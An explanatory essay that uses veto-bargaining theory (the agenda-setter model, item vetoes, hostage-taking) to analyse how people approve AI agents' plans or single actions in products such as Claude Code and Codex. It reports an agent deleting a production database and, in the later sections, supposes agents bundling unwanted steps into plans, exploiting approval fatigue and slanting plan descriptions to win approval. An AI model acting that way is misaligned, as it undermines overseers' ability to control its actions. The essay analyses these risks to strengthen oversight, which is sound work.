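# Approving an AI's whole plan or each part of it: what the package veto and the line-item veto show about human oversight

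## Two ways to say yes: the whole proposal or its parts

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as editing files, running commands and operating websites. An agent's mistakes can destroy or leak data, so most agents on the market stop at some point to ask a person for permission. Their designers must decide how much a single permission covers. Under whole-plan approval, the person makes one decision on everything the agent proposes to do in a task, while under item-by-item approval, they decide on each part separately.

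Similar rules govern the executives who sign laws. The US president must accept or reject an entire bill, while most state governors can strike single provisions from a spending bill and let the rest take effect. Political scientists have studied both rules for decades, but little published work applies their results to AI agents. Most conclusions about agents drawn from research on vetoes are therefore inferences by analogy, which need checking against direct evidence of how agents and their reviewers behave.

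### One task under both rules

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database from a server in its office to a cloud provider. The agent inspects the server and plans seven steps. It will make a backup, create an empty database at the provider, copy the records across, check that the two sets match, point the company's website at the new database, close forty staff accounts that nobody has used for a year, and delete the old database.

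Under whole-plan approval, the manager receives a list of the seven steps and approves all of them or none. A manager who likes the first six but would rather keep the old database for another month must either accept its deletion or go without the move, at least until the agent writes a different plan.

Under item-by-item approval, the agent asks permission before each step, such as running the backup command or creating the new database, and waits for an answer. The manager can allow six steps and refuse the seventh. The drawback is that the manager is interrupted more often than the list of steps suggests, because each step usually breaks down into several commands. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, note that one ordinary programming job, reorganising the login code of an application, can set off dozens of approval prompts.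 A manager who sees only the current command may also find it hard to judge, because its purpose often depends on the commands that follow.

The deletion is a realistic worry. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to settings that gave the agent write access to live systems during development. If they are right, the problem was what the agent could do without asking, and grouping approvals differently doesn't help when an action is never submitted for approval.

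### The terms

The proposer (the legislature or the AI agent) writes the proposal, and the approver (the president, governor or human overseer) may accept or reject it. A bundle is a set of items that the proposer offers for a single decision. A package veto is the right to accept or reject a bill only as a whole. An item veto, also called a line-item or partial veto, is the right to strike single provisions and let the others take effect.

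The reversion point is what happens if the approver says no. It is usually the status quo, which here means the old server keeps running. The approver compares the proposal with the reversion point rather than with an ideal plan, so a manager whose old server is about to fail will approve a worse plan than a manager whose server is fine.

Let v(S) be the value to the approver of carrying out a set of items S, with the reversion point counted as zero. Under a package veto, the approver accepts the full bundle N if v(N) is greater than zero. Under an item veto, the approver keeps the subset of N with the highest value. If the move itself (the first five steps) is worth 10 to the manager, closing the unused accounts adds 1, and deleting the old database straight after the move subtracts 4, then the full bundle is worth 7 and the manager approves it under a package veto. With an item veto, the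 manager strikes the deletion and gets 11. This assumes that the agent offers the same seven steps under both rules, but a proposer who knows the rule has reason to offer different ones.

Items are separable when the value of each does not depend on which others the approver accepts. Then v(S) is the sum of the values of the items in S, and the approver can accept every item with a positive value. Closing the unused accounts is separable because it adds 1 whether or not the database moves. The deletion is not separable, because it subtracts 4 once a working copy exists elsewhere but would be a catastrophe without one. Pointing the website at an empty database would be nearly as bad. Much of what an agent does depends on its other actions in this way, which limits how far an approver can pick and choose.

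### Who holds which veto

The US president has only the package veto. Congress tried to change this with the Line Item Veto Act of 1996, but the Supreme Court held the act unconstitutional two years later. Governors in 44 states have an item veto, according to both the political scientist Brown (2012) and Ballotpedia's *Line item veto authority over state budgets*, which uses figures from the National Association of State Budget Officers. The exceptions are Indiana, Nevada, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Rhode Island and Vermont. State item vetoes typically apply only to appropriations bills, the laws that authorise spending. Brazil's constitution lets the president veto any bill in whole or in part, and Congress can restore the vetoed parts by majority vote.

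Wisconsin shows why the grouping of items matters. In the nineteenth century, according to the government-relations firm MultiState, the state's legislature passed appropriations one at a time and the governor signed or vetoed each. In the twentieth century, lawmakers began to combine them into large budget bills, which the governor had to sign or veto as a whole. The legislature had changed how much each veto covered without changing the governor's formal veto power.

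Wisconsin governors have an exceptionally fine-grained partial veto. In 2023 Governor Tony Evers received a budget that authorised an increase in school funding for "the 2023-24 school year and the 2024-25 school year". He struck out words and digits until the authorisation ran to "2023-2425", extending it by some four hundred years, according to CSG Midwest's *Extent of Wisconsin governors’ veto authority again in hands of voters* (2026). The state's supreme court upheld the veto. Voters had already barred governors from combining parts of several sentences into a new one, and Goldstein's *Two Republican constitutional amendments pass, one fails. Here’s what that means* (2026) reports that they limited the power again in November 2026. An item veto therefore needs a rule about what counts as an item, because an approver who can cut finely enough can create a law that the proposer never wrote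 and would never have passed.

### How AI agents ask for approval

Makers of AI agents define an item in several ways at once. In the broadest survey, Wang and colleagues examined 21 production systems as of April 2026, including coding agents, agents that operate a computer, and office platforms. Fifteen have runtime approval, meaning the agent pauses during its work until a person allows or refuses something. Sixteen let the user set boundaries, such as which folders or websites the agent may reach, and fourteen let someone write standing rules. Most mature products combine these controls. The survey relies on public documentation, so it covers the controls companies describe, not how people use them.

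The most common unit of runtime approval is the single command. Wang and colleagues list Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), Cursor, Windsurf, Manus and GitHub's Copilot CLI as working this way by default. A slightly coarser unit is the tool call, where the person approves the use of a named function, such as sending an email, rather than a literal line of code. The agent-building kit LangChain and ChatGPT's Actions do this. Approval of a plan is much rarer. The main commercial example in the survey is Devin, a coding agent that stops at two checkpoints, where it waits for a person to review first the plan and then the finished code changes. The session grant, at the coarse end, lets a user permit a whole class of actions until the work is over.

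A prompt for a single action often offers more choices than yes and no. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that wants to run a program's tests. The user sees a short description and the exact command, and can answer yes, yes without being asked again for commands of that form, yes with a switch to a more automatic mode, or no. The second answer turns a decision about one item into a decision about a large and partly unknown set of future items. In Claude Code, a saved permission of this kind for a command carries over into later sessions on the same project, while permission to edit files lapses when the session ends. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that users of the code editor VS Code can allow something once, for the session or always, and can limit the grant to one command, website or folder. GitHub's command-line agent reads and searches files freely but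 asks before each potentially destructive action, and the user can allow a tool once or more broadly.

Bundles occur even at this level, because an agent can join several commands into one line and present a harmless command and a risky one as a single request. Claude Code checks each command in the line separately, so permission for one does not cover another. When the user permanently approves the line, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each command. VS Code applies a similar test. If any command lacks permission, though, the user normally has to approve or reject the whole line, which amounts to a small package veto within a system of item-by-item approval.

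Some products offer whole-plan approval as a mode. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and drafts a plan but, in ordinary use, cannot edit the source code until the user approves. The user then has three main choices: approve the plan and let the agent proceed in automatic mode, approve it but review each edit, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor, a power that neither a president nor most governors have over a bill.

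The middle choice comes closest to a governor's item veto. A governor reads the entire budget before striking individual lines, whereas a person who answers prompts one by one, with no plan, decides on each part without seeing the whole. The analogy between the item veto and item-by-item approval is therefore weaker when the agent has not shown its plan first.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes both kinds of approval for an agent that works inside a web browser. In the older version of the side panel, with manual approval switched on, the agent presents a plan that names the websites it will visit and the approach it will take. Once the user approves, the agent works independently within that plan and needs new permission to depart from it. The newer panel has no such plan, and in manual mode the agent requests approval before each action. In both versions, a few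 actions, such as downloading a file, need their own permission, even if the user has already approved a plan.

Google has argued for shifting attention from an agent's actions to its plans. When it introduced its coding platform Antigravity, it called reading through raw tool calls "tedious" and offered task lists, implementation plans and screenshots for people to check instead. Users can comment on these while the agent keeps working, but this feedback doesn't amount to a veto. The command-line version has separate settings for reviewing such documents and for permitting tools. Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* shows a configuration with both set to require review.

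Other designs reduce the number of requests by having the agent ask only before it crosses a set boundary. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that in the standard configuration, the agent can edit files and run commands within the project folder without asking, but needs approval to change anything outside it or use the internet. In the customer database example, the agent could draft the migration scripts without approval but would need it before first connecting to the cloud provider. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that this kind of sandbox cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84 percent.

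Since the survey, the approver has begun to change too. In April 2026 Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. By November, new interactive Claude Code sessions generally started in what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those that go beyond the request. OpenAI offers an optional reviewer agent for requests that would otherwise go to a person. VS Code has a setting in which a model screens each call and refers the ones it does not approve to the user. People still choose the mode and can set rules that force a prompt, but in these modes a machine now makes most of the item-by-item decisions.

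### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

| | Legislature | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Congress or state legislature | The agent |
| Approver | President or governor | User or other human overseer, sometimes through a second model |
| Bundle | Bill, especially a large budget bill | Plan, or several commands in one request |
| Item | Provision or appropriation | Step, command or tool call |
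| Package veto | Sign or reject the bill | Whole-plan approval |
| Item veto | Strike single provisions | Item-by-item approval |
| Reversion point | Existing law, or no new spending | The system as it stood when the agent asked |
| After a refusal | Override vote, or a new bill | A new draft |

The roles line up well enough to make the theory of vetoes worth applying. Three differences affect what one may conclude from it.

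A legislature's gains matter because its members represent voters. When a governor accepts an unwanted road project to get a school budget through, the people who wanted the road are better off. Whether AI systems have interests that matter morally is unsettled. If they do not, an item that serves the agent's aims and not the user's is simply a loss, because no one whose interests matter benefits from it. The agent's insistence on an item can still be useful to the manager, since it may reflect information about the database that the manager lacks.

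The approver of an AI's plan can also stop or retrain the AI, whereas a governor cannot end the legislature's session at will or change its preferences before the next budget. But these powers often belong to different people. A manager can halt the agent at any moment, while the company that built the model usually decides whether to retrain it. A manager with a badly behaved agent may therefore be in a position more like a governor's.

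Finally, an agent can produce new proposals quickly and with little effort. A legislature whose bill fails has to assemble a majority again, perhaps months later, which is partly why a take-it-or-leave-it offer is hard to refuse. The manager who objects to the deletion can reject the plan, say why, and expect another one within minutes, so there is less pressure to accept the whole bundle. But the agent can also submit one variant after another, and a reviewer's scrutiny tends to decline as requests accumulate, a problem known as approval fatigue.

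## Why a take-it-or-leave-it offer favours the proposer

A proposer who knows that the approver will accept anything better than the reversion point can keep most of the benefit of a deal. The standard account of this advantage is the agenda-setter model, which Romer and Rosenthal (1978) developed in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* to explain local votes on public spending in the United States.

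In their model, an official such as a school superintendent wants the largest budget that voters will pass. The voters can approve the official's figure or fall back on a level set by law, such as zero or last year's spending. If rivals competed to name a figure, they would settle on the amount the median voter wants, with half the electorate wanting more and half wanting less. But when only one official may propose a budget, voters can't hold out for that amount because nobody will offer it.

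### Bargaining over one issue

The simplest version of the model has a single approver. Cameron and McCarty (2004) apply it to the US president and Congress in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*. Every possible policy is a point on a line, such as the size of a school budget in millions of dollars. The approver has an ideal point a and prefers whichever policy is closer to it. If the reversion point is q, she accepts a proposal x when |x − a| ≤ |q − a|. When q is below a, she accepts anything from q to 2a − q, which is as far above a as q is below it. The proposer offers the point in this range that it likes best.

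Suppose a governor wants to spend 6, the legislature wants to spend 10, and spending will be 4 if no bill passes. The governor accepts anything from 4 to 8, so the legislature proposes 8. She is no better off than with no bill, since 4 and 8 are both 2 away from her ideal. This assumes she says yes when indifferent, but in practice the legislature could offer slightly less than 8. If the legislature wanted 7, it would get 7, and the governor would gain, but only because their aims were close. If it wanted 3, no change could please both of them, and spending would stay at 4.

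The worse the reversion point (the outcome if no bill passes) is for the governor, the more she will accept to avoid it. The table varies only the reversion point, keeping her ideal at 6 and the legislature's at 10.

| Spending if no bill passes | What the governor accepts | Outcome | Governor's distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Only 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 | 2 |
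| 2 | 2 to 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 to 12 | 10 | 4 |

In the last two rows, the legislature gets its ideal, just as it would if the governor had no veto. Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, concludes more generally that an executive's influence depends largely on how close the status quo is to what the executive wants. A governor who is content with current law can protect it, but one who badly needs a change has little say over which change she gets.

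### Evidence that the reversion point matters

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that asks voters to pay for a new bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve. In a cost-benefit analysis, however, once a new bridge is worth building, its best size does not depend on the condition of the old one.

Romer and Rosenthal also applied the model to zero-base budgeting, a reform then before Congress that would have made federal programmes justify their whole budgets from zero every five years. They warned that the reform, which its supporters hoped would cut waste, could raise spending on programmes that most legislators wanted to keep, because an agency could then present its budget as the only alternative to having no programme. They thought a reversion point above zero would control such budgets better.

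In Oregon, a school district that wanted to spend more than a legal limit needed its voters' approval. This limit was the reversion point, and it depended on the district's tax base in 1916. It therefore varied widely between districts for reasons that had little to do with current schooling, which made it possible to test how the reversion point affected the budgets officials proposed. In some districts, it was too low to keep the schools open. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that a reversion point below about $211 per student would close the schools, and that officials in districts just under this threshold proposed budgets 14.3 percent higher than officials in districts just above it. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4 to 25 percent, so the size of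 the effect is less certain than its direction.

Oregon later changed the rule so that, from 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected a budget could still spend at least as much as in the previous year. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. Two of the model's inventors worked on both studies, but the change in the law is good evidence because it altered the reversion point while leaving officials in control of the proposals.

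### Several issues: the circle and the box

If a bill covers only one issue, the right to strike out whole items adds nothing to the right to reject the bill, but the two vetoes differ once it covers several. Brown extends the model to two issues by treating a policy as a point on a plane, with one issue on each axis. The approver still prefers whichever policy is closer to her ideal in straight-line distance.

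Under a package veto, she accepts any point that is no farther from her ideal than the status quo is. With two issues, these points fill a circle centred on her ideal, with the status quo on its edge. With three, they fill a sphere. For any number of issues, she accepts a point x if Σ(xᵢ − aᵢ)² ≤ Σ(qᵢ − aᵢ)², where a is her ideal, q is the status quo and i runs over the issues.

Under an item veto, the approver can judge each issue on its own, so a proposal survives intact only if |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ |qᵢ − aᵢ| on every issue. These points form a box that fits inside the circle and touches it at the corners. If a bundle is inside the circle but outside the box, the approver would accept it whole but would strike something from it if she could. The gap between the two shapes grows with the number of issues. The box fills at most 64 percent of the circle with two issues, 37 percent of the sphere with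 three, and 11 percent of the equivalent shape with five.

In one example, the status quo is (0, 0), the approver's ideal is (3, 4) and the proposer's ideal is (−1, 7). The status quo and the proposer's ideal are both 5 away from the approver's ideal, because √(3² + 4²) = √(4² + 3²) = 5. The proposer's ideal therefore lies on the edge of the circle of outcomes the approver would accept, so the proposer can offer exactly what it wants, and the approver accepts but gains nothing.

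On one issue, policy moves from 0 to −1, further from her ideal of 3. On the other, it moves from 0 to 7, which is closer to her ideal of 4 than 0 was. The gain on the second issue is just large enough to make up for the loss on the first, so the proposer obtains a change on the first issue that she would never have accepted on its own.

With an item veto, the approver accepts anything from 0 to 6 on the first issue and from 0 to 8 on the second. The proposer wants to go below 0 on the first, so that issue stays at 0. The proposer still gets the 7 it wants on the second. The outcome is (0, 7), and the approver's distance from her ideal falls from 5 to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24. She doesn't need to strike anything, because a proposer who expects the veto will leave out the unwanted change.

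The outcome depends heavily on whether the approver can accept part of a change. Brown treats each issue as one item, which she must accept or reject whole. In Miller's model, an executive with an item veto can also cut a change part of the way back towards the status quo, as a governor could if a spending increase of 7 consisted of seven separate grants. If the approver in the example had that power on both issues, she would cut the 7 to 4 and end up only 3 from her ideal.

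| Rule | Outcome | Approver's distance from her ideal | Proposer's distance from its ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | (0, 0) | 5 | 7.07 |
| Package veto | (−1, 7) | 5 | 0 |
| Item veto, whole issues only | (0, 7) | 4.24 | 1 |
| Item veto, with partial cuts | (0, 4) | 3 | 3.16 |

### How often the difference matters

In the example, the proposer's ideal lies where the package veto is especially weak, and political scientists have disagreed about how typical such cases are. Carter and Schap (1990), in *Line-Item Veto*, argued that both supporters and opponents of an item veto for the president had exaggerated its importance. Their model implied that its supposed effects "arise only in select settings". According to Brown, they had drawn a diagram much like the example above but supposed that such arrangements were rare. They thought the gap between circle and box would usually be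 small, or the proposer's ideal would lie where the proposer couldn't use the gap.

Brown agreed about the geometry and tested the guess about frequency by computer. He simulated 100,000 bargains for each number of issues from one to ten, placing the approver's ideal, the proposer's ideal and the status quo at random. An item veto would have left the approver better off in 50.5 percent of the bargains with two issues and 75.3 percent of those with three.

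Brown measured each side's gain as how much closer policy came to its ideal than the status quo had been. An item veto raised the approver's average gain by 38.4 percent with two issues and 116.8 percent with five. It lowered the proposer's average gain by 21.7 percent with two issues and 38.1 percent with five.

Bundling did almost eliminate deadlock in the simulation. About a third of the bargains over one issue ended with no change, compared with only two in 100,000 over two issues. But many of the extra agreements were worth nothing to the approver. In about half of the bargains over two or more issues, the proposer moved policy to a point that left her exactly as well off as before.

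Brown's frequencies follow almost entirely from the assumption that, on any issue, the proposer's ideal is either closer to the approver's ideal than the status quo is, or farther away. If it is closer on every issue, the approver is happy to accept the whole package, and an item veto doesn't help her. If it is farther on every issue, she gains nothing under either rule. In every mixed case an item veto helps, because she can accept the improvements without also accepting changes that make her worse off on other issues.

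Let s be the chance that, on a given issue, the proposer's ideal is closer than the status quo to the veto holder's ideal. With n independent issues, an item veto helps with probability 1 − sⁿ − (1 − s)ⁿ. Brown drew the proposer's ideal and the status quo from the same distribution, so s is one half. The formula then gives 50 percent for two issues and 75 percent for three, which nearly matches the simulation.

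The simulation therefore works out what happens if the legislature's wishes are as likely as not to improve on current law in the governor's eyes, not how often real governors would benefit. If s is 0.9, because the two sides mostly agree about what needs changing, an item veto helps in only 18 percent of bargains over two issues and 27 percent over three. Carter and Schap's guess looks reasonable for a short bill from a friendly legislature, but much worse for a long one, since the figure reaches 65 percent for ten issues even with s at 0.9.

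Brown also checked whether the size of the gains depended on how he had set up the bargains. In one variation, the governor insisted on a small gain before signing, and the model penalised the legislature for every issue it added. In others, he took the positions from estimates of where members of Congress stood in 1967–68 and 2009–10. With two issues, the item veto still raised the governor's average gain by 34 to 36 percent. None of these versions let the legislature choose which issues to combine. Brown expects that the item veto would matter even more if the legislature bundled issues deliberately.

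An "issue" here means something on which people's views vary independently, so a bill with a hundred provisions may contain only a few issues. Brown's example is a bill that changes the tobacco tax and pays for a new motorway. The two provisions count as one issue if both provoke the same argument about the size of government, but as two if people see the tax as a question of children's health and the motorway as a question of infrastructure.

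### What the proposer has to know

Rosenthal himself later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The basic version assumes that the proposer knows exactly what the approver will accept, that there is only one round of bargaining, and that the approver is one person or a group that behaves like one. Brown's version also assumes that the items are separable, and where they aren't, the box no longer describes the approver's choices.

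A proposer with full information never makes an offer that the approver will refuse, so, as Cameron and McCarty point out, we cannot judge the veto's power by counting vetoes. A governor who never vetoes a bill may be getting her way every time because the legislature anticipates her objections, or the legislature may know how to give her just enough to get her to sign.

Real proposers make mistakes. In the Oregon study, voters rejected the first budget in 42 of the 111 districts, which shouldn't happen if officials know what voters will accept. Uncertainty can also lead a proposer to give the approver more choice. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) analyses a proposer who is unsure which offers would fail and can let the approver pick one option, or none, from a menu. When the risk of a veto is high enough, the proposer does best to let the approver choose freely.

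The proposer may also control what the approver knows. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023), the proposer decides how much evidence to produce along with its offer. If the two sides' aims are likely to differ enough, the proposer gains by revealing part of the truth. Its best strategy can be to arrange a test with only two possible results.

Under full information, an approver can't get a better offer by refusing and waiting. Cameron and McCarty describe a result by Primo (2002), in whose model the proposer can make a new offer after every veto, with or without a limit on the number of rounds. However patient either side is, the proposer makes the same offer as in the one-round game, so an approver who refuses will only be offered the same thing again.

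Refusal works better when the proposer is unsure what the approver wants or has reason to compromise. President Gerald Ford vetoed a $3.3 billion military bill because it required notice to Congress before bases closed. Congress then passed a nearly identical bill with that clause modified, and Ford signed it. Miller suggests that repeated bargaining of this kind tends to end between the proposer's best outcome and the approver's.

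An approver does even better if she can commit before the proposer moves. In the budget example with a reversion point of 4, suppose the governor announces that she will veto anything except 6, the budget she wants. If the legislature believes her, it will pass 6, because it prefers 6 to 4. But the threat is hard to make believable, because she would rather sign a bill for 7.5 than return to 4.

Approval by a group can be a much weaker check on a proposer than approval by one person. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a proposer who faces majority votes over several rounds and can adapt each proposal to the result of the last. In one example, three voters choose among four policies. The proposer gets its favourite in three rounds, even though the voters foresee every step and all three prefer the starting policy. The same two voters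 approve all three changes, because each time rejection would lead to an outcome they like even less.

Ali and colleagues show that, given enough rounds, the proposer can always reach its favourite outcome if every other policy can be changed in some way that both it and a majority prefer. This condition rarely holds when the dispute involves one or two issues but almost always holds with three or more. A proposer can therefore gain by adding an unrelated issue, even one already settled to its liking. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) describes a related danger in a single round of voting, where someone who controls the agenda can group issues so that popular measures fail. Unlike the three voters, a single approver with an unconditional veto never has to accept an outcome she likes less than the reversion point, provided she understands what she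 is approving.

### What follows for an AI's plan

The application to AI agents is an inference, and it fits best when a plan includes many unrelated choices. A plan to move a customer database might also specify which country the records will be stored in, how long to keep the logs, which monitoring software to install and who gets administrator access. If the manager can only approve or reject the plan as a whole, she may accept choices she would have refused individually because she wants the move to go ahead.

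In the earlier example, the seven-step plan was worth 7 to the manager. An agent with aims of its own could add unwanted items that reduced this value by almost 7 and still expect approval. If the old server were about to fail and the move were worth 20 to her rather than 10, that limit would rise to 17. The model therefore suggests that whole-plan approval protects her least in an emergency. It also suggests that, however she groups approvals, she can protect herself by keeping the old server in working order, so that rejecting a plan does her less harm.

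The number of questions matters even when the agent is not hostile. Suppose a plan settles ten independent questions, and the agent's preferred choice on each has a 90 percent chance of improving on the current arrangement. By the formula above, there is a 65 percent chance that the manager would do better with an item veto. However, the formula counts small improvements as well as large ones, and leaves out the extra time needed to make ten decisions instead of one.

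The more an agent knows about the manager, the more it could exploit her position. An agent that has worked with her for months may predict her answers better than a legislature can predict a governor's. It usually also writes the description of the plan, so the results on persuasion are relevant if its aims differ from hers. If it knows what she will tolerate, being able to ask easily for a new plan may protect her less than it seems to. Sending a plan back helps her only if the agent responds to her objection rather than presenting much the same bundle again.

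Unlike most governors, the manager can have software enforce a standing rule, such as a ban on deleting databases, without asking her again. Such a rule could serve as the commitment that governors find hard to make, provided she doesn't lift it whenever a tempting plan arrives.

She can also end the agent's monopoly on proposals, the kind of monopoly that gives Romer and Rosenthal's official so much power over voters. A governor can't get a competing budget from another legislature, but a manager can easily ask another agent for a second plan and compare the two. The competition would be weaker if both agents ran on the same model, because they might have the same preferences.

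## Hostage-taking and useful trades

The power to strike single items can leave an approver worse off. Some bundles are what political scientists call logrolls, trades in which each side accepts an item it dislikes to get one it values more. An approver with an item veto could keep the item she values and strike the one she dislikes, and a proposer who expects this won't offer the trade.

Hostage-taking also ties an item the approver dislikes to one she badly wants, but the proposer wants both items and gives up nothing. In 2013 Republicans in Congress threatened not to raise the debt ceiling, the legal limit on federal borrowing, unless entitlement programmes were also reformed. President Barack Obama accused them of holding the country hostage. *Veto Institutions, Hostage-taking, and Tacit Cooperation* (Fox and Polborn, 2022) opens with this episode and builds a model in which both hostage-taking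 and logrolls can occur.

### Five projects

In the model, one party controls the legislature and writes a bill, and the other holds the executive and decides whether to accept it. The bill can contain any of five projects. One is universal, such as flood defences for the whole state, and is worth u to each party. The other four are partisan, and each party has a good one and a bad one.

When a good partisan project passes, the party that favours it gains B and the other party loses 1 − B. B is more than a half, so the gain exceeds the loss. For a bad partisan project, the gain is b and the loss is 1 − b, with b less than a half, so the loss exceeds the gain. Payoffs add up across projects, which makes the projects separable, and both parties get zero if nothing passes. With B = 0.7 and b = 0.2, the payoffs are as follows:

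| Project | Worth to the proposer | Worth to the approver |
|---|---|---|
| Universal project | u | u |
| Proposer's good project | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Proposer's bad project | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Approver's good project | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Approver's bad project | −0.8 | 0.2 |

Suppose the flood defences are worth 1.2 to each side. Under a package veto, the proposer adds both of its own projects and neither of the approver's. The approver gets 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.1, which is slightly better than nothing, so she signs. The proposer gets 1.2 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 2.1. With an item veto, the approver would strike both additions, so the proposer offers only the flood defences and each side gets 1.2. The combined payoff rises from 2.2 to 2.4, because the proposer's bad project lowered it by more than the good project raised it.

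Now suppose the flood defences are worth only 0.2 to each side. If the proposer adds just its own good project, the approver gets 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and vetoes the bill. To get its own project through, the proposer has to include the approver's good project too. The bill then gives each side 0.2 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the approver signs.

An item veto prevents this trade. The approver would strike the proposer's project, avoiding a loss of 0.3, and keep her own. The proposer would be left with 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so it offers only the flood defences, and each side gets 0.2. The approver would do better if she could commit to striking nothing, but the proposer has no reason to believe her.

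The ranking of the two vetoes flips because the package veto has two effects. It lets the proposer exploit how much the approver wants the flood defences, and it assures the proposer that the approver can't take her share of a deal and cancel the rest. The first effect matters more when the approver values the flood defences highly. If she values them little, the proposer has to offer her something in return for her agreement, and the assurance makes that offer possible.

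| Rule | Proposer, u = 1.2 | Approver, u = 1.2 | Proposer, u = 0.2 | Approver, u = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package veto | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Item veto | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Alternating item veto | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The last row belongs to a rule that Fox and Polborn devised to stop hostage-taking while keeping the trades.

### Which veto does better, and for whom

With these values of B and b, the package veto produces an even trade only when u is below 1 − B = 0.3. When u is between 0.3 and 2 − B − b = 1.1, the proposer adds its good project and offers nothing in return. When u is above 1.1, the proposer adds its bad project too.

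A more valuable universal project can therefore hurt the approver. If the flood defences are worth 0.29, she gets a fair trade and a payoff of 0.69. If they are worth 0.30, the proposer no longer needs to include her project, and her payoff falls to zero.

Fox and Polborn rank the rules by the average payoff of the two parties, since either may control the legislature in future. By this measure, the item veto is better than the package veto only when u is at least 1.1. When u is between 0.3 and 1.1, the package veto gives the higher average, even though the approver would prefer an item veto. If u is 0.5, the package veto gives the proposer 1.2 and the approver 0.2, while the item veto gives each of them 0.5.

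The package veto looks better when the gains from trade are larger. If B = 0.9, b = 0.4 and u = 0.5, the proposer offers the universal project, both of its own projects and the approver's good one. The approver gets 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.6 + 0.9 = 0.7, compared with 0.5 under an item veto. The bill includes a project that does more harm than good, but she is still better off than if she could strike it. Whenever B + b is greater than 1, the item veto gives a lower average payoff than the package veto, however valuable the universal project is.

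Indridason (2010), in *Executive veto power and credit claiming*, also finds a drawback to the item veto, using a different model in which politicians want credit for local spending. The item veto does not necessarily reduce that spending, and it makes it harder for the executive to get the level of public goods she prefers.

This analysis assumes that the approver will accept any bill that leaves her slightly better off. Fox and Polborn point out that in experiments, people sometimes reject lopsided offers that would have made them money, and proposers often offer more than they need to. Real hostage-taking may therefore be less extreme than a split of 2.1 to 0.1.

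### Letting both sides strike items

Under the alternating item veto, the executive can strike items from a bill, and the legislature can then strike items from what remains. They take turns until nothing is left or one side strikes nothing.

Suppose u is 1.2 and the bill contains the flood defences and both good projects, so that each side would get 1.6. If the approver strikes the proposer's project, her payoff rises to 1.9 for the moment. But the proposer would then strike her project, because it lowers the proposer's payoff by 0.3, and both would end up with 1.2. She foresees this, so she leaves the bill unchanged.

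Hostage-taking fails under the alternating veto. If the proposer offers the flood defences with only its own two projects, she strikes both projects. The proposer has nothing of hers to strike in return, so it gets 1.2 instead of the 1.6 it would get from a fair trade. If it adds its bad project to the fair trade, she strikes only the bad project, and the proposer accepts the result. In the model, the alternating veto therefore leads to the fair trade whatever the value of u.

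Fox and Polborn know of no country that uses the alternating veto, but some Latin American countries have a similar but simpler veto. Tsebelis and Alemán (2007), in *Poderes de agenda condicionales en América Latina*, report that presidents in Colombia, Paraguay and Panama can veto parts of a bill but cannot put the remainder into force themselves. For anything to become law, the legislature must either accept the remainder or override the veto. In Argentina and Brazil, the remainder can become law without the legislature's consent.

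Fox and Polborn call the rule in the first three countries "no partial enactment". It protects the trade when u is 0.2. If the approver strikes the proposer's good project, the proposer lets the whole bill die because the remainder is worth −0.1 to it. The approver would then get zero rather than 0.6, so she strikes nothing.

The protection fails when u is 1.2. The proposer would then accept the remainder, because it is worth 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 to the proposer, and the approver would get 1.9. Now the approver is exploiting how much the proposer wants the flood defences. A proposer who expects this will offer the flood defences alone. The proposer could also pass the flood defences and the two good projects as separate bills. The approver could not profitably break up the second bill, because the proposer would reject what was left without its own project. But Fox and Polborn suspect that this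 solution would work less well with many projects.

Their model also leaves out overrides. According to Tsebelis and Alemán, a majority of all members in both chambers can override the president in Colombia and Paraguay, while Panama requires two thirds. A united majority party in Colombia could therefore restore what the president struck, which would make the president weaker than in the model.

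The alternating veto also has weaknesses. If the legislature decides what counts as an item, it can put the whole bill into one, leaving the executive with only a package veto. Problems also arise if she can shrink a project without removing it. In one example from Fox and Polborn, the executive can shrink the proposer's good project. The bill that passes then also includes the executive's wasteful project, so that the legislature can credibly threaten to strike it if she makes the cut.

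People often justify an executive's veto by arguing that she represents the whole population and must restrain a legislature captured by special interests. But the alternating veto treats the two sides as equals who bargain, which makes little sense if only one of them has a claim to decide.

### Trades over time

A trade that an item veto would destroy in a single round may survive if the parties expect to deal with each other again. In the full model, control of each branch changes hands at random. When one party holds both branches, the veto doesn't restrain it, because the approver wants what the proposer wants. That party passes the universal project and both of its own, and the other party gets −0.9 when u is 0.2.

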